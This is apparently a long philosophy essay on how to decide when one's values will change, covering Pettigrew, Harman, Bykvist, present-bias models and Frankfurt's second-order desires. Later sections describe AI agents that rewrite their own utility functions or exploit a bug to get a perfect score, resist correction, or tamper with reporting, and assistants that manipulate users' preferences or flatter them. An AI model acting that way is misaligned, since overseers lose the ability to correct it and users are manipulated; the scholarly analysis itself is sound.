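Pettigrew adapts one of these in the case of Deborah, who has decided to have a baby but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. She now strongly prefers to wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had another instead. Should she conceive now because she will be glad she did?

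Almost everyone thinks she should wait. Harman reaches the same verdict about a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby, and traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't by then be worse informed or a worse judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given question doesn't change. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom one loves. Once the girl is a mother, she will have a child to love, and this will make it reasonable for her not to wish the child away, but she doesn't have that reason yet.

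Harman still thinks the reasoning about the paper was good. She would be glad she had worked because working was the better choice, so her future gladness was evidence for working. Future gladness does not support a choice if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. On these grounds she rejects the reasoning of someone who joins the army reserves because they will come to admire toughness and respect for authority. Aneri's argument for joining the police is almost the same.

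In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what parents say about it. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist.

Harman treats gladness as a sign that an option is good. On a theory like the one Parfit tests, getting what one wants is part of what makes a life good, so future preferences matter for more than what they indicate. Pettigrew gives them weight of this kind, but thinks that reasoning from gladness uses the wrong comparison. We can see why by giving Deborah some invented ratings:

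| Deborah's ratings | Child conceived now | Child conceived in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 9 |
| Later, if she conceives now | 10 | 4 |
| Later, if she waits | 4 | 10 |

Deborah compares the 10 in the second row with the 4 next to it to find out whether she would be glad to have conceived now. But the 4 is the rating a mother who didn't wait would give to having waited, and Deborah will never be that mother if she waits. Pettigrew would compare the 10 she will give her life if she conceives now with the 10 she will give it if she waits. These are equal, so her present preference for waiting breaks the tie.

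This gives the right answer only because Pettigrew assumes that the two later ratings are the same. Harman describes Mary, who has four children, a career she enjoys and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would be mildly glad to have been prudent, but passionately glad to have the child once it existed. Harman thinks she still shouldn't have it. If Deborah's love for a child with a tragic prognosis were similarly strong, the first 10 might be a 13, and only her present preference would count in favour of waiting. Pettigrew could reply that the strength of an attachment isn't the same as how highly a person rates their life, but he would then need some other way to measure the rating.

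Deborah's own ratings may also be the wrong basis for judging her choice. Much of the unease about her case comes from the thought of a child who will face cancer at forty. That child can't complain that waiting would have made them better off, since waiting would have produced someone else. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be wrong to create a person in these circumstances, but the answer doesn't depend on which choice Deborah would later endorse.

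### Regret either way

Pettigrew's Cheragh also wants to write a novel, but her problem is the opposite of Deborah's. Writing it will raise her literary standards, and the book would be good enough by her present standards but not by her new ones. She will regret either choice, because she will judge the book by her new standards if she writes it and by her present ones if she doesn't.

| Cheragh's later ratings | Novel written | Novel not written |
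|---|---|---|
| If she writes it | 3 | 5 |
| If she doesn't | 8 | 6 |

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius has discussed the principle that, roughly, one should never do what one will regret. This does not help Cheragh, because it rules out both of her options. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) raises the same problem with marriage. Suppose you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you stay single. Bykvist answers that your feelings about a life matter only while you are leading it, so you should ignore both regrets and compare how you would feel about being married while married with how you would feel about being single while single.

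For Cheragh, this means comparing the 3 in the first row with the 6 in the second, so she shouldn't write the novel. But if her new standards came with a much deeper enjoyment of books, the first row might be 7 and 9. She would then do better to write it, since 7 is more than 6, although she would still wish she hadn't. Pettigrew's method compares the same later ratings as Bykvist's, but it also gives weight to what Cheragh thinks of each life now.

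Pettigrew argues that it can be reasonable to choose something knowing you will later prefer the alternative, because a person can wish things had turned out differently without thinking they decided badly. Cheragh might wince at her novel and still accept that she was right to write it. He supports this with an example of two set menus. The first begins with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it ends with lemon sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and it ends with chocolate. You will prefer chocolate whichever menu you pick, but you should clearly pick the first.

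This is a good argument against choosing by flavour alone, but a less convincing example of regret. A diner enjoying the sorbet would like to have chocolate instead, but wouldn't want to swap the whole meal for one in which they hated their dessert. If the diner values pleasure, they never regret the meal as a whole. Cheragh's regret is harder to dismiss because she will think the novel is bad, not merely that it gives her little pleasure.

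Bykvist's comparison, like Aneri's, needs a common scale because the 3 and the 6 come from different sets of standards. Judging whether Cheragh would regret the choice doesn't require one, since the 3 and the 5 both come from the standards he would have as a novelist. People may find it natural to ask whether they will be glad partly because they can answer without comparing how strongly two possible selves would feel.

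### Leaving some desires out

Neither Bykvist's proposal nor whole-life ratings can rule out taking a pill that makes a person love their life. A natural fix is to exclude some future desires from the calculation.

One version ignores desires that the choice itself would create. The philosopher Caspar Hare pressed Harman on an idea of this kind, that nobody can justify an action by a fact that depends on their doing it. That is too broad as it stands, since the relief from a headache depends on taking the aspirin and is an excellent reason to take it. The idea is more plausible if we restrict it to preferences. Another version counts only desires that the person has both before the choice and after it. If Chinara's wish to have written a book depends on her starting to write, the results are as follows:

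| Case | Score each moment | Ignore desires the choice creates | Count only desires held before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream for Friday | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate, if what counts is a desire for pleasure |
| Parfit's drug | Take it | No reason to take it | No reason to take it |
| Chinara | Don't write | No reason to write | No reason to write |
| Aneri | Police | Conservation | No lasting preference if she joins the police |
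| Deborah | Either | Wait | Wait, if what counts is a desire for a healthy child |
| Cheragh | Don't write | Write | No lasting standard if she writes |

Both repairs work for the drug case but less well for others. If we ignore desires that the choice creates, Aneri is left with only her present values, and the result is the same as on the present-aim view in exactly the cases where the two were supposed to differ. This repair also implies that Cheragh should write the novel, because the decades she will spend embarrassed by it don't count. If we instead count only lasting desires, the answer depends on how we describe them. For example, on Monday the customer doesn't want chocolate but does want pleasure. Similarly, Deborah will always want her child to be healthy, but she won't always want the child she would have had by waiting.

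Harman has a different objection to ignoring the desires a choice creates. She suggests there may be reasonable aversions, the reverse of a mother's love. Someone might be right to do something and yet reasonably wish afterwards that they hadn't, and if they didn't do it, they would be glad. They would have the same later preference whatever they chose, so the choice wouldn't have created it, but it would still be a mistake to reason from it. Harman looks for an example in torture, doesn't find a convincing one, and leaves open whether such aversions exist.

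A more ordinary example is the brother who hates broccoli. If he would come to like it only by choosing to eat it, the choice would create the new taste. Under both repairs, he would therefore have no reason to learn to like broccoli, unless we go back to saying that he wanted pleasure all along. That is harder to say about someone deciding whether to become a parent. If they leave out the love they would feel for the child, they might have to decide mainly based on money and lost sleep. Yet that love, like the addict's craving, is absent before the choice and exists because of it. A rule based only on when and how a desire began can't include the parent's love and exclude the craving.

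## What happens when future utility functions are included in the present one?

Another approach includes all of a person's later desires in their present utility function, rather than leaving some out. The person still decides by that one function, but it gives some value to outcomes that will satisfy their later utility functions. What they should do depends a great deal on how they build the present function.

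### Maximising whatever one comes to value

The student with the unstable values wondered whether it would be reasonable to deliberately redefine utility so that the expected future scored as highly as possible. A commenter on *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The commenter argued that its utility function refers to paperclips, and would be "recursive and empty" if it referred to "my utility function" instead.

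We can see why by writing the instruction down. A utility function that values only its own satisfaction has to meet the condition

U(outcome) = U(outcome)

Every possible assignment of numbers meets it, including one that ranks misery first, so the condition gives no reason to prefer anything. Mixing in some real content doesn't rescue the idea. Suppose a person values an outcome at u for its own sake and also gives a weight of a, below 1, to their own present satisfaction:

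U = u + aU, and therefore U = u ÷ (1 − a)

If a is 0.5, every number doubles. That is only a change of scale, so the extra clause does nothing.

Adding "whatever it becomes" only postpones the problem. If today's function copies tomorrow's, and tomorrow's copies the one for the day after, none of them mentions an outcome. The chain gets some content only if a later function names something, such as a garden or a quiet life. When the person can't affect which function that will be, copying it is a definite policy and often a sensible one. When they aren't sure which it will be, they can follow another commenter's suggestion and weight each possible function by its probability:

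value = Σ P(future function) × score by that function

For example, the student might think there is a 70% chance of still loving mathematics at thirty and rating a life of teaching it at 8, and a 30% chance of rating that life at 2. If both ratings are on the same scale, teaching would be worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2.

A problem arises when the choice affects the probabilities, because the student could then raise the score without improving the life, just by becoming someone who gives every life a 10.

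Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, describes a similar fault in a machine meant to satisfy everyone's preferences. If it counts the preferences of everyone who exists at any time, it might kill the living and create people who are easier to please, or persuade the living to be content with the world as it is. If it counts only the preferences of people alive when it decides, that incentive disappears, but its goal changes whenever someone is born or dies. It would then best achieve its present goal by rewriting itself to keep serving the people alive at the time of the rewrite. Later generations would count only as far as those people cared about them.

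One reader replied that only a badly programmed machine would do this, because "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on the time. It could mean the rule "serve whoever is alive" or the result of applying that rule today, "serve these particular people". The reader is right that a machine with the rule as its goal would have no reason to freeze the list, but it would again have a reason to fill the list with people who are easy to please. Similarly, a single person can either keep today's values for good or serve whichever values they have later, and then have a reason to acquire ones that are easy to satisfy.

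### Two ways to care about a later self

A father might pay for his daughter's tattoo because she will love it, or refuse because he thinks she will be better off without it. He may care about her equally in both cases. Similarly, people can want a later self to be satisfied by its own standards, or to have whatever they now think is good for it.

Aneri's choice depends on which kind of concern she has. Suppose she starts with her present ratings of 3 for police work and 5 for conservation work, and adds her later satisfaction, by her later standards, with a weight of w:

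police work = 3 + 10w

conservation work = 5 + 5w

Police work wins when w is above 0.4. This is the same trade-off as the 0.29 threshold for a weighted average, since 0.29 is about 0.4 times the remaining 0.71. Her present ratings must leave out her wish to be content later, or her later contentment would be counted twice.

Suppose Aneri cares about her later self in the father's second way and scores her later life by her present standards. Police work is then worth 3 + 3w and conservation work 5 + 5w, so conservation scores higher however large w is. She could care more about her future than about anything else and still never do what the police officer would want. Telling people to care about their future selves is therefore not enough, because the disagreement is often about what such care involves.

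Most people probably have both kinds of concern. Aneri might want to enjoy her work in ten years, but only if she still has the independence she now values. She would then be using her present standards to choose which later satisfactions to count, rather than simply adding a later utility function to her present one.

### When each self counts the other

A later self can also care about an earlier one. A retired officer might be glad that she enjoyed her twenties, or sorry that she spent them at a job she disliked. If each self counts the other's total satisfaction, the two utilities refer to each other:

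U₀ = u₀ + aU₁

U₁ = u₁ + bU₀

Here u₀ is what the present self gets from its own part of the life, and u₁ is what the later self gets from its part. The weight a measures how much the present self cares about the later one, and b measures the reverse. The definitions are circular, but they aren't empty, because u₀ and u₁ bring in content from outside the circle. If we put the second equation into the first and collect the terms in U₀, we get

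U₀ = (u₀ + a·u₁) ÷ (1 − ab)

U₁ = (u₁ + b·u₀) ÷ (1 − ab)

With a and b both at 0.5, u₀ = 2 and u₁ = 4, the present self's total is 4 ÷ 0.75, about 5.33, and the later self's is 5 ÷ 0.75, about 6.67. The present self gets 2 from its own time and 2 from half of the later self's 4. The remaining 1.33 arises because the later self is pleased that the present self is pleased, which pleases the present self in turn. Each round trip is a quarter as strong as the one before, so the total is 4 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …), which converges to about 5.33.

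The repeated effects of each self's total on the other's die away only if ab is below 1. If a and b are both 1, the equations can hold only when u₀ and u₁ add up to zero, so they have no solution for almost any life. If both are 2, the formula gives the present self a total of −3.33 in a life where everything is good, and improving either part of the life would lower the total further. The sum therefore loses its meaning if each self cares about the other's total more than its own.

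The circle doesn't change how the present self ranks options. Dividing by 1 − ab only changes the scale, so the present self ranks them by u₀ + a·u₁, as it would if the later self didn't care about the present one. The later self ranks them by b·u₀ + u₁. The two rankings are the same only when ab equals 1, where the formula fails because it divides by zero.

Some disagreement is therefore bound to remain. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a new life gives the present self 5 and the later self 2. The present self prefers this life to the one above by 8 to 5.33, while the later self prefers the one above by 6.67 to 6. They disagree even though each has fully included the other's utility function in its own.

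### How concern for later selves produces present bias

People usually look forward when they plan, so economists tend to leave out concern for past selves. With b at 0, there is no circle. But a new effect appears when a life has more than two stages, even if the person's values never change.

*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) starts with someone who has just won a trip to Hawaii that begins in two weeks. In the standard model, the person's overall well-being today includes the trip, discounted for the delay. Next week it will include the trip with a smaller discount. If today's self considers only what next week's self will consume that week, it ignores that next week's self will be better off with the trip ahead of them. Galperti and Strulovici think that anyone who properly looks ahead will care about their overall well-being at every later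 date, including how they will then feel about what is still to come.

Suppose each self adds up its own immediate utility and the total well-being of all later selves:

U₀ = u₀ + αγU₁ + αγ²U₂ + αγ³U₃ + …

The factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces concern with each further step into the future. The factor α applies once to every later self and measures how strongly the person responds to future well-being in general. It is unrelated to the α in projection bias. Next year's self uses the same formula, starting from next year.

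To find out how much today's self cares about an experience two years away, we have to count the routes by which it affects today's total. There is a direct route through U₂, with a weight of αγ². There is also an indirect one, because U₁ includes U₂ and today's total includes U₁. It has a weight of αγ × αγ, or α²γ². Together they come to αγ²(1 + α). An experience three years away has four routes, since it may or may not pass through each of the two selves in between, and their weights add up to αγ³(1 + α)². In general, an experience t years away gets a weight of

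αγᵗ(1 + α)ᵗ⁻¹ = βδᵗ, where β = α ÷ (1 + α) and δ = γ(1 + α)

These are the weights of the present-bias model, which was supposed to describe people who give the present special treatment. With α = 1 and γ = 0.45, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9:

| Years ahead | Weight on that self's total well-being | Routes | Weight on that year's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 1 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 2 | 0.405 |
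| 3 | 0.091 | 4 | 0.365 |

A person who makes a plan with these weights may later abandon it. For example, they might have to choose between a reward worth 6 next year and one worth 8 the year after. Today the early reward is worth 0.45 × 6 = 2.7. The late one would give 8 to the self who receives it and 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 to next year's self, who looks forward to it. Today's self counts both and gets 0.2025 × 8 + 0.45 × 3.6 = 3.24, so the person plans to wait. A year later, the choice is between 6 immediately and 3.6 from looking forward to the late reward, so they take the 6.

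The distant reward counts twice in the plan, because two later selves benefit from it, but only once when the time comes. The person's view changes because a benefit to next year's self is then simply part of that self's own total, and the extra weight today's self gave to the year after is gone. The person never overvalues the moment for its own sake.

Galperti and Strulovici credit the formula to the economists Maria Saez-Marti and Jörgen Weibull, who derived the same equivalence in 2005 while studying when discounting is consistent with altruism towards later generations. The 2013 paper applies it to a single person and gives conditions on preferences that lead to it.

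The bias disappears if each self counts only the next one. The formula is then

U₀ = u₀ + δU₁

and if we replace U₁ by u₁ + δU₂, and so on down the line, experiences get the ordinary weights 1, δ, δ², δ³. With δ = 0.9, the person prefers the later reward today by 6.48 to 5.4 and still prefers it next year by 7.2 to 6. Galperti and Strulovici prove that, for someone whose preferences have the same form at every date, this is the only time-consistent case. Such a person isn't indifferent to the distant future, since every later self still matters through the chain. But they find the arrangement odd. Applied to a family, it would mean that your grandparents care about you only because your happiness makes your parents happy.

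This argument is about what to care about, but Galperti and Strulovici go further and call one reading of the standard model logically inconsistent. The winner of the trip can correctly predict that next week's self will be looking forward to Hawaii and still care only about being in Hawaii. This concern would be narrower than theirs, but it wouldn't rest on a false belief about next week.

We also can't tell from the algebra why real people are present-biased. Someone who simply gives extra weight to today and someone who cares about the well-being of every later self will make the same choices if their β and δ match. To tell them apart, we would need other evidence, such as whether making the future more vivid changes what people choose. Galperti and Strulovici interpret α as vividness, and suggest that a campaign against smoking could work by making future harm easier to imagine, even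 if it gives people no new information. In the formula, a higher α raises both β and δ. So the bias comes from caring directly about selves beyond the next one, but among people who do, those who care more strongly are less biased.

Estimates from people's choices imply that this concern fades quickly. Galperti and Strulovici take a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95 from earlier research, which correspond to an α of about 2.33 and a γ of 0.285. With these values, a person gives an experience five years away about 81% of the weight of an experience one year away, but gives the total well-being of their self five years away less than 1% of the weight they give next year's. A person can therefore seem patient about future experiences while having little direct concern for distant selves.

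The model can also explain why people sometimes want to get something unpleasant over with. Let α be 2 and γ be 0.4, and suppose someone has to have a colonoscopy worth −10 in the next few days. It counts as −10 if they have it today, −8 tomorrow, −9.6 the day after and −11.5 the day after that. They would choose tomorrow, because waiting longer adds more days of dread. Here δ is 1.2, which works only over a limited period. Over an endless future, the sum grows without limit unless δ is below 1, much as it does for two selves when ab reaches 1.

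Economists who judge what is good for a present-biased person often ignore β and use only δ. Galperti and Strulovici suggest that this may be a mistake, since a person with a β below 1 can directly take into account more of their future selves than a person with a β of 1. That is a fair defence of the person's concern for the future, but it doesn't settle which of their choices to respect. In the example with the two rewards, today's self wants to wait and next year's self wants the 6, even though both include every later self in the same way.

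### Would a rational agent change its own goals?

The selves in these formulas all keep the same values. Researchers who study artificial agents consider a harder case, in which an agent can rewrite its own utility function. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. If the paperclip maximiser gave up its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, and if it also began to want staples, it would have to divide its steel between the two.

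In a common illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he wants people to live and can predict what he would do after taking it. He would refuse even if he were sure that the later Gandhi would be satisfied. The pill might give him desires that are much easier to fulfil than his desire for peace between nations.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next step. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises a discounted sum of them. The researchers compared three ways of calculating that sum:

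- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function and assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, but predicts how its modified self will actually behave.

Their example is an agent whose task is to play chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent averages 0.6 per move if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops caring, with a discount factor of 0.9. From the next move on, the totals are:

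| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gets the highest possible score and no longer needs to play well. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a change is always optimal for this agent. They worry most that it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no reason either to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and might wreck its own code by accident. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. It can still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its calculations, as long as its later versions keep choosing well by the original function.

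Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He assumed that an agent would modify itself only if it expected a strict gain, reasoning that the effort would otherwise be pointless. He showed that such an agent would not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model, any policy that is optimal for a realistic agent is safe in this sense, however the agent chooses between equally good options.

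Their theorem leaves other problems open. It doesn't stop the chess agent from tampering with the program that reports the results of its games, because that would change the evidence, not the goal. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it would resist correction. If the designers wanted its goal to change as it learned more, a realistic agent would have a reason to stop itself from learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical study of agents that are part of the world they predict, still lists safe changes to an agent's own goals as a question for future research.

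The hedonistic calculation scores each moment by the values held at that moment, and the chess agent's command is a complacency pill. The realistic calculation is the present-aim view with good forecasting. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they admit that the realistic agent's success by this measure is "nearly tautological", so their result doesn't show that the present-aim view is the rational one. The measure makes sense for an engineer who wants a machine to keep doing its job. But a person can't use it to decide whether their present values deserve that much authority, because using it assumes that they do.

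*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues more directly that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. A rational agent must take the means to the goals it currently has. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it holds. This argument is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

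The argument works best for a goal that fades without any decision. It seems weaker for Gandhi, because swallowing the pill is an action, and he still wants people to live when he chooses it. Taking the pill leads to more deaths than refusing it, so he is choosing badly by his current goal if instrumental rationality covers plans whose results come later. He is not choosing badly if it covers only what an agent is aiming at from one moment to the next, but then there would also be little reason not to burn tomorrow's train ticket.

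Even a realistic agent may have reasons to change what it wants. Someone who wants to speak Italian but finds grammar dull might benefit from developing a love of Italian films, a new desire that serves the old one. The risk is that the new desire persists when it no longer serves the old one, for example if they watch the films with subtitles and stop learning Italian. An agent might also change its goal as part of a bargain, if others would reward it enough for wanting something different. In these cases the change is better according to the agent's present utility function, so they are exceptions to goal preservation but not to the rule that the agent chooses by its present function.

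### Which self should an assistant serve?

An AI assistant faces this problem when the preferences of the person it helps change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant aims only to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice would end up content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

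In one model, a person has a set of possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one to another. The simplest example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he never wants it to do so. Once he believes them, he wants it to always show him more, even if he later stops believing. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an assistant that scores each moment by Bob's values at that moment will convert him.

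No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so someone has to decide which of them to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that make this decision in different ways:

| Objective | How it scores what happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment by the values the person then has | Rewards making people easy to please |
| Final | Everything by the person's last values | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
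| Initial | Everything by the person's first values | Can lock those values in |
| Natural shifts | Each moment by the values the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping values improve further, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the person's values must develop as they would have anyway | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic | Only the next step, by present values | Misses long-term harm and limits what the assistant can do |
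| Privileged | Everything by one set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction, and among those, one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble those of everyday systems. Carroll and colleagues say that recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have something like the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They say the usual way of training language models on human judgements is similar to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore score well by flattering the reader or hiding information.

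An assistant that scores everything by the person's first values may still change those values, although this scoring looks like the safest choice because the assistant gains nothing from the change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his first values will push him to become a poet and keep him at it even when he is miserable and wants to stop. Having the assistant look only a short way ahead does not solve the problem either. Converting Bob raises the assistant's score only from the third step, so a shorter horizon would protect him. But a system that looks just one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust its recommendations less later.

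The last objective in the table seems the fairest, since no self can complain that it would have been better off without the assistant. But when a person chooses for themselves, its advice depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose Aneri will take the conservation job unless she acts. Her present self rates police work lower, so the rule forbids her to switch. Now suppose she has already accepted the police job and would have to write a letter to withdraw. The officer she might become rates conservation work at 1 and police work at 10, so the rule forbids her to withdraw. Her possible selves and their ratings are the same in both cases, but the advice is reversed because the job she gets by doing nothing is different. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that even for an assistant, it can be hard to say what inaction would be.

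They also point out that a different story can reverse our judgement of an example without changing any of the numbers. If the assistant were offering Bob lessons in a subject he expected to hate and would come to love, many people would want it to persist. A formula that uses only these numbers must treat the lessons and the conspiracy theories alike, because the model leaves out whatever makes one change better than the other. They conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change, though they think assistants could still learn to make acceptable compromises, as people do when they help one another.

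Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to supply some of what is missing. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which change partly through contact with technology. They propose to control how an AI system influences the development of preferences, rather than choosing one moment's preferences as the target. The changes should be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and should leave people more able to act for themselves. These conditions would give a designer grounds to treat the lessons and the conspiracy theories differently. But requiring endorsement still leaves open which self must endorse the changes, since Bob the believer may reflect at length and be glad that he saw the videos.

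Bob's original self might want not to become the kind of person who enjoys the videos, however much he would enjoy them, and his ratings of the videos don't express that wish. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent it directly, because the reward functions rate what happens to Bob in a given state of mind, not the change from one state of mind to another.

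## Can preferences about preferences settle the matter?

Bob's wish not to become someone who enjoys the videos would be a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Such wishes are common. Pettigrew says he enjoys reality television and spy fiction but would rather enjoy Handel and Virginia Woolf. A commenter on *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* liked ice cream but would have welcomed a change that made them like vegetables and hate ice cream. A person might use wishes like these to decide whether to side with their present or later values, because the wishes are about exactly that choice.

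Pettigrew's test case is Giang, who values seriousness in his reading, career and conversations, and doesn't value frivolity. When his friends joke among themselves, he could join in and would enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he would like to value frivolity a little more and seriousness slightly less. He thinks his friend Gail has the balance right, and he is sure that his preferences would move towards hers if he spent more time with her. His first-order preferences, which are about how to spend his time, are against spending more time with her, but his second-order preference about what to value is in favour.

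### Wanting to have a desire

The best-known account of such wishes is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and he might sensibly make sure he can't. Usually, though, when people want to have a desire, they want it to move them to act. Someone who wishes they were keener to concentrate on their work wants to end up working. Frankfurt calls this kind of wish a second-order volition.

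Frankfurt illustrates the difference it makes with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the wish to refrain, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The second has no view about which of his desires should move him to act. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term that also covers animals and very young children. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade.

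Giang doesn't quite fit this scheme. Frankfurt thinks a person can want a desire to govern their actions only if they already have that desire, and Giang seems to have no desire for frivolity. But in a footnote Frankfurt mentions a possible exception, in which a man admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves them. Giang's admiration for Gail is a milder case of this.

Frankfurt was trying to explain what makes someone a person and what it is for their will to be free, not to offer a rule for choosing between present and later values. He set no standard for second-order volitions, which he said a person could form in a "capricious and irresponsible" way. Frankfurt (2005) argues that we can take ourselves seriously because we can step back from our thoughts and monitor them. But people can watch their desires closely and still judge them badly.

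### A preference as one more outcome

Richard Jeffrey's article "Preference among Preferences", published in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), brought these wishes into decision theory. Jeffrey treated having a preference as one more way the world might be, which a person can rank like any other outcome. Suppose a smoker has these utilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
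| Wants to smoke | 5 | 3 |
| Wants to abstain | 1 | 8 |

The smoker currently wants to smoke, so only the first row is relevant to what they do tonight, and they prefer smoking (5) to abstaining (3). If people usually act on their preferences, wanting to smoke leads to a utility of 5 and wanting to abstain leads to 8, so the smoker would prefer to want to abstain. All four numbers belong to one utility function, so the smoker's preferences contain no cycle or contradiction, though the smoker may feel torn.

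The smoker wishes to change only because they care about something besides what they do. If smoking were worth 5 and abstaining 3 regardless of what the smoker wanted, wanting to smoke would lead to an outcome worth 5 and wanting to abstain to one worth 3, so the smoker would be content with wanting to smoke. The chess-playing agent kept its goal for the same reason. In the table, abstaining is worth 8 if the smoker wants to abstain, because they then have no craving to fight, or perhaps because they are proud of having changed. Giang must likewise value something about having Gail's outlook other than the jokes it would lead to, since he currently thinks those jokes are worthless.

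On Jeffrey's account, a second-order preference is part of the same present ranking as everything else the person cares about. We need a further reason to give it special authority in deciding between present and future values.

### Weighting values by the wish to have them

Pettigrew considers a rule that lets preferences about preferences settle the decision. He imagines deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. He would currently rather remain childless, but he would like to be someone who preferred being a parent, and he expects that adopting would lead him to prefer it. Under the simplest form of the rule, he should do whatever will give him the first-order preferences he most wants to have, so he should adopt. This form takes no account of how well his life would then satisfy those preferences. If he came to want a child but the agency turned him down, he would have the preference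 he wanted but no child.

The version Pettigrew thinks may be better weights each utility function the person could have by how much they want to have it:

value of an option = Σ (second-order utility of having function i) × (score of the option by function i)

Suppose Giang has one free evening a week, and can spend it at a reading group or with Gail and her friends. By his present values, the reading group scores 10 and Gail's company scores 3. By values like Gail's, they would score 5 and 9. If his second-order utility is 0.3 for keeping his present values and 0.7 for having Gail's, then

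reading group = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5

Gail's company = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2

and he should see Gail. But utilities have no natural zero, so we can add 1 to both second-order utilities without changing anything about what Giang wants. The weights are then 1.3 and 1.7, the reading group scores 21.5, Gail's company scores 19.2, and the advice is reversed. The rule therefore needs a real zero for how much Giang wants a set of values, as well as a common scale for the values themselves. The simple form avoids this difficulty because it uses only the order of his second-order preferences.

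Pettigrew finds something close to the rule in *Big Decisions*, by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), who was interested in the limits of decision theory. In the mid-1980s, her essay *Opting* had suggested that the theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment. As a blog post from Oxford University Press (2021) explains, she used the term "rationality base" for everything a person draws on when deciding, such as their beliefs and desires. A big decision changes that base in some crucial and irreversible way. For example, someone deciding whether to become a parent has to weigh the costs and benefits from their present outlook, although the choice is going to change it.

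A preference about which outlook to have may not avoid this problem, even though it compares the outlooks themselves. Giang's wish to be more like Gail is also part of his present rationality base. If a decision can change what he enjoys, it can also change the kind of person he wants to be.

### When both kinds of preference change

Pettigrew's first objection rests on the fact that second-order preferences can also change. Suppose someone prefers to be childless and is glad to have that preference. If they adopted, they would come to prefer being a parent and would be just as glad of that preference. To decide whether to adopt, they would have to choose between their present and future second-order preferences, which is the same problem they faced with their first-order preferences.

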